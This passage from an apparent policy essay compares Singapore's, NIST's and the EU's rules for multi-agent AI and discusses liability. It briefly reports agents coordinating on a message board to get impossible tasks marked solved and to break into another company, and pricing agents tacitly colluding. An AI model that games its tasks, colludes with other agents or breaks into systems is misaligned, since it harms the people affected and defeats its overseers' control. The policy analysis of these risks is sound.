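In January 2026, Singapore launched guidance for companies that use agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry, calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. A later version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), appeared in May, and the agency updated it in June. After feedback from more than 60 companies, the new version added a discussion of risks that arise among several agents.

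Some of these risks can arise inside one company. For example, a customer-service agent may offer refunds to settle complaints quickly while an agent assigned to protect revenue blocks them. Other risks involve several companies, as when their pricing agents watch one another and settle on higher prices.

The framework assigns nearly every job to the organisation that deploys the agents. Its leaders decide what the agents are for, its technical staff build in the limits and monitor the agents, and designated people approve risky actions. IMDA advises organisations to test agents together as well as separately, and prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt. That preference is consistent with the results from the Cournot market and the rebuilt town, where written bans and threats of punishment were much less effective than working controls.

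Dayos, a software company in Singapore, applies the framework to requests for computer support. It sorts them by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check the agent's work:

| Share of requests | Typical request | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password reset | Resolve it with the user, with a human audit of a sample every two weeks |
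| 30% | Failed connection between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Change to security settings | Nothing |

This is a sensible use of limited human attention, and nobody has to follow every step an agent takes. It works because one company can set the categories and stop the agent. Two companies with different categories would need to agree on whose categories apply when their agents deal with each other.

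The framework has much less guidance on dealings between agents from different organisations. IMDA accepts that testing becomes harder once agents cross organisational boundaries, especially if one side can't inspect the other's system. It mostly advises companies to settle duties by contract, ask suppliers for disclosures and restrict what outside agents can reach. The drug company MSD, for example, by default confines agents that come with a supplier's software to that supplier's own system. This reduces the risk, but it also prevents much of what agents from different suppliers could do together.

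IMDA also wants each agent to have a unique identity tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Tying an agent to a supervising agent helps establish who is responsible only if the chain of supervisors ends with a person or an organisation.

Companies don't have to follow the framework. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that they remain legally accountable for what their agents do either way.

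### American standards still in preparation

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), a programme of voluntary guidelines, shared protocols and research. The research includes work on identity and authentication for "secure human-agent and multi-agent interactions". The law firm Pillsbury says the initiative could lead to guidance that influences procurement requirements. For now, the initiative leaves industry to write the standards and does not itself penalise anyone who ignores them.

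A separate NIST project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, is more specific. It selects security measures from the agency's general catalogue and adapts them to particular uses of AI. One of the five proposed uses is a system of several agents. As of October 20, 2026, the only draft on the project's page was an outline for a different use, predictive AI. The project's new name comes from an executive order of September 29 that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

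Even when it is finished, this guidance will probably cover only part of the problem, because it is meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Better credentials and access controls would have helped against the break-in at Hugging Face, but they would do little about agents acting as sellers that use valid credentials, read public prices and stop undercutting one another.

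### The EU AI Act and the single system

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others that it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market (the provider) must state the system's purpose, assess its risks, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The organisation that uses the system (the deployer) must assign competent people to oversee it. National authorities can fine either of them.

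The Act does not have a separate category for agents, but its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include them. High-risk systems must withstand errors that arise from their interactions with people or other systems, and their technical documentation must describe how they interact with other AI. These duties still concern what happens to one system. If a company sells a team of agents as a single product, the duties could cover the whole team. If two companies' agents meet in a market, each company answers for its own product, but nobody is the provider of the market.

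Many agents also fall outside the high-risk list, including ordinary ones that buy servers or set the price of shoes. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but they have no similar duty towards other agents. This rule would therefore do little for the company whose help desk fills up with agents.

A voluntary European code of practice from July 2025 lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies that developers of the most capable general-purpose models should consider. A developer can test its own model for these tendencies, but can't test every population of agents that the model will join.

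The 2024 text of the Act set August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months.

| | Singapore | United States (NIST) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Binding |
| Setting purposes | The deploying organisation's leaders | Left to each organisation | Legislators ban some uses, and providers state what a system is for |
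| Writing rules | The deploying organisation, with advice from IMDA | Industry, with NIST's help | Legislators, with details from standards bodies |
| Watching | The deploying organisation | Not yet settled for groups of agents | Providers, deployers and public authorities |
| Enforcing | The deploying organisation | Left to each organisation | Public authorities |
| Changing rules | IMDA revises the framework | NIST and industry | Legislators, and the Commission for some parts |
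| Interaction between agents | Covered within an organisation, thinly beyond it | A research topic and a planned use | Covered only as it affects one system or model |

None of the three assigns any of these jobs to the agents. A company could let its agents write working rules for one another and still comply, but it would remain responsible for the results.

### California's suit against OpenAI

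When an agent causes harm, the usual legal approach is to hold its operator responsible, or sometimes the model's developer. This can work even if no single agent chose the outcome, as long as one company operates or developed all the agents involved. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

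The allegation is about what the company did before the attack, so the state may not need to show which of about 700 agents was decisive. OpenAI trained the models, launched the agents and chose the safeguards, which places the case in the Australian report's first tier. It is harder to establish what the company should have foreseen. OpenAI might argue that no one could have predicted that agents would use a message board to organise a break-in. California could reply that agents had already left one another notes during training in May. The court has not yet decided the case.

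A victory for California would give developers a strong reason to test groups of agents and to monitor them while they run. It would settle much less about a population with many owners. If the 700 agents had belonged to 700 companies, each company could have argued that its agent played only a small part and that the attack would have happened without it.

### When no step was decisive

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives three reasons why investigators may fail to attribute a harm. The record may be incomplete. It may be complete but too complicated to show which step mattered. Or the harm may have come from many reasonable actions together, with no single decisive step. Better logs help with the first two problems but not the third.

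The report describes a hypothetical market in which shoppers' agents choose among a few insurers or energy suppliers. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and thousands of agents switch their users to it at once. The supplier raises its price in response to the surge, so the agents all move to the next cheapest supplier, which then does the same. Each agent gets its user a good deal and each supplier responds sensibly to demand, but together they make the market unstable. A customer who loses money because of this has nobody obvious to sue.

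Price-fixing raises a similar difficulty. Competition law in America and Europe mainly prohibits agreements and other coordination between firms. A firm that independently matches a rival's public price usually breaks no rule, even if its agent has learned that undercutting is unprofitable. Investigators might find evidence of coordination in the agents' logs, but the logs may contain none if the agents only watched prices.

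New European rules on defective products will help some victims. They treat software as a product and require courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that connect to it. They apply to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. But they cover only injuries, damage to property and loss of data, so a buyer whose only loss was paying too much gets nothing.

### Suing the group

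Christian List's theory suggests treating the group itself as responsible. In Franklin and Rachman's interview, he says an agent must represent its surroundings in some way, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals. A well-organised company meets these conditions, but a crowd moving through a square does not, although its movement may form patterns that nobody planned.

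List also distinguishes agency from good collective performance. The political scientist Nicholas Miller used students' answers to multiple-choice exams to create an imaginary student who always gave the most common answer. This student did much better than the average real one. Pooling answers can therefore make a group more capable without giving it goals, so a population that performs well isn't necessarily an agent that could be held responsible.

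July's agents arguably met all three conditions for a few days. Their message board gave them a shared picture of the situation, most of them worked towards getting impossible tasks marked as solved, and together they broke into another company. The shoppers' agents are more like the crowd, because they react to the same prices but have no common goal or organisation. List's account therefore fits July's agents, for whose actions there was already one obvious defendant, better than it fits the market, where the law is least adequate.

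List sees company law as a template for closing "responsibility gaps", cases where harm occurs but no individual is to blame. A company can be liable even when no employee or director personally is, and it pays from its own assets. He recognises that this is harder with AI, because a group of agents may have no assets.

A legislature could require such groups to hold money or insurance, and Franklin mentions that Argentina's government is considering legal status for companies run by AI. Such status could give victims someone to sue, but could also protect the people behind the agents. An operator might put its agents in a shell company with a small deposit, collect the profits, and leave the company to face any claims. Holding both the group and its operators liable would prevent this, but someone would still have to find the operators.

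### Where nobody has to answer

A shared agreement can fill part of the gap by allocating losses in advance. A marketplace could run a compensation fund, like the pool that Ghoroghi considers for buildings, and pay claims without deciding whose agent was at fault. The Australian report similarly recommends attaching responsibility to roles before anything goes wrong. But an agreement among sellers doesn't automatically protect their customers, who usually have no part in writing it, so legislators may have to require the fund.

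The open tier has no agreement to which such a term could be added. An agent may also keep running after its owner has lost track of it, or may have been set up to have no owner. The Australian report leaves the legal status of such agents to lawyers and legislators.

Stopping a failure that spreads through several platforms may require all of them to pause at once, and no standards body has brought their operators together to plan for this. An operator that halted everyone's agents to contain an attack might face claims from businesses whose lawful work it interrupted. The Australian report finds the operator's legal protection unclear, so a cautious company may wait for another to act first.
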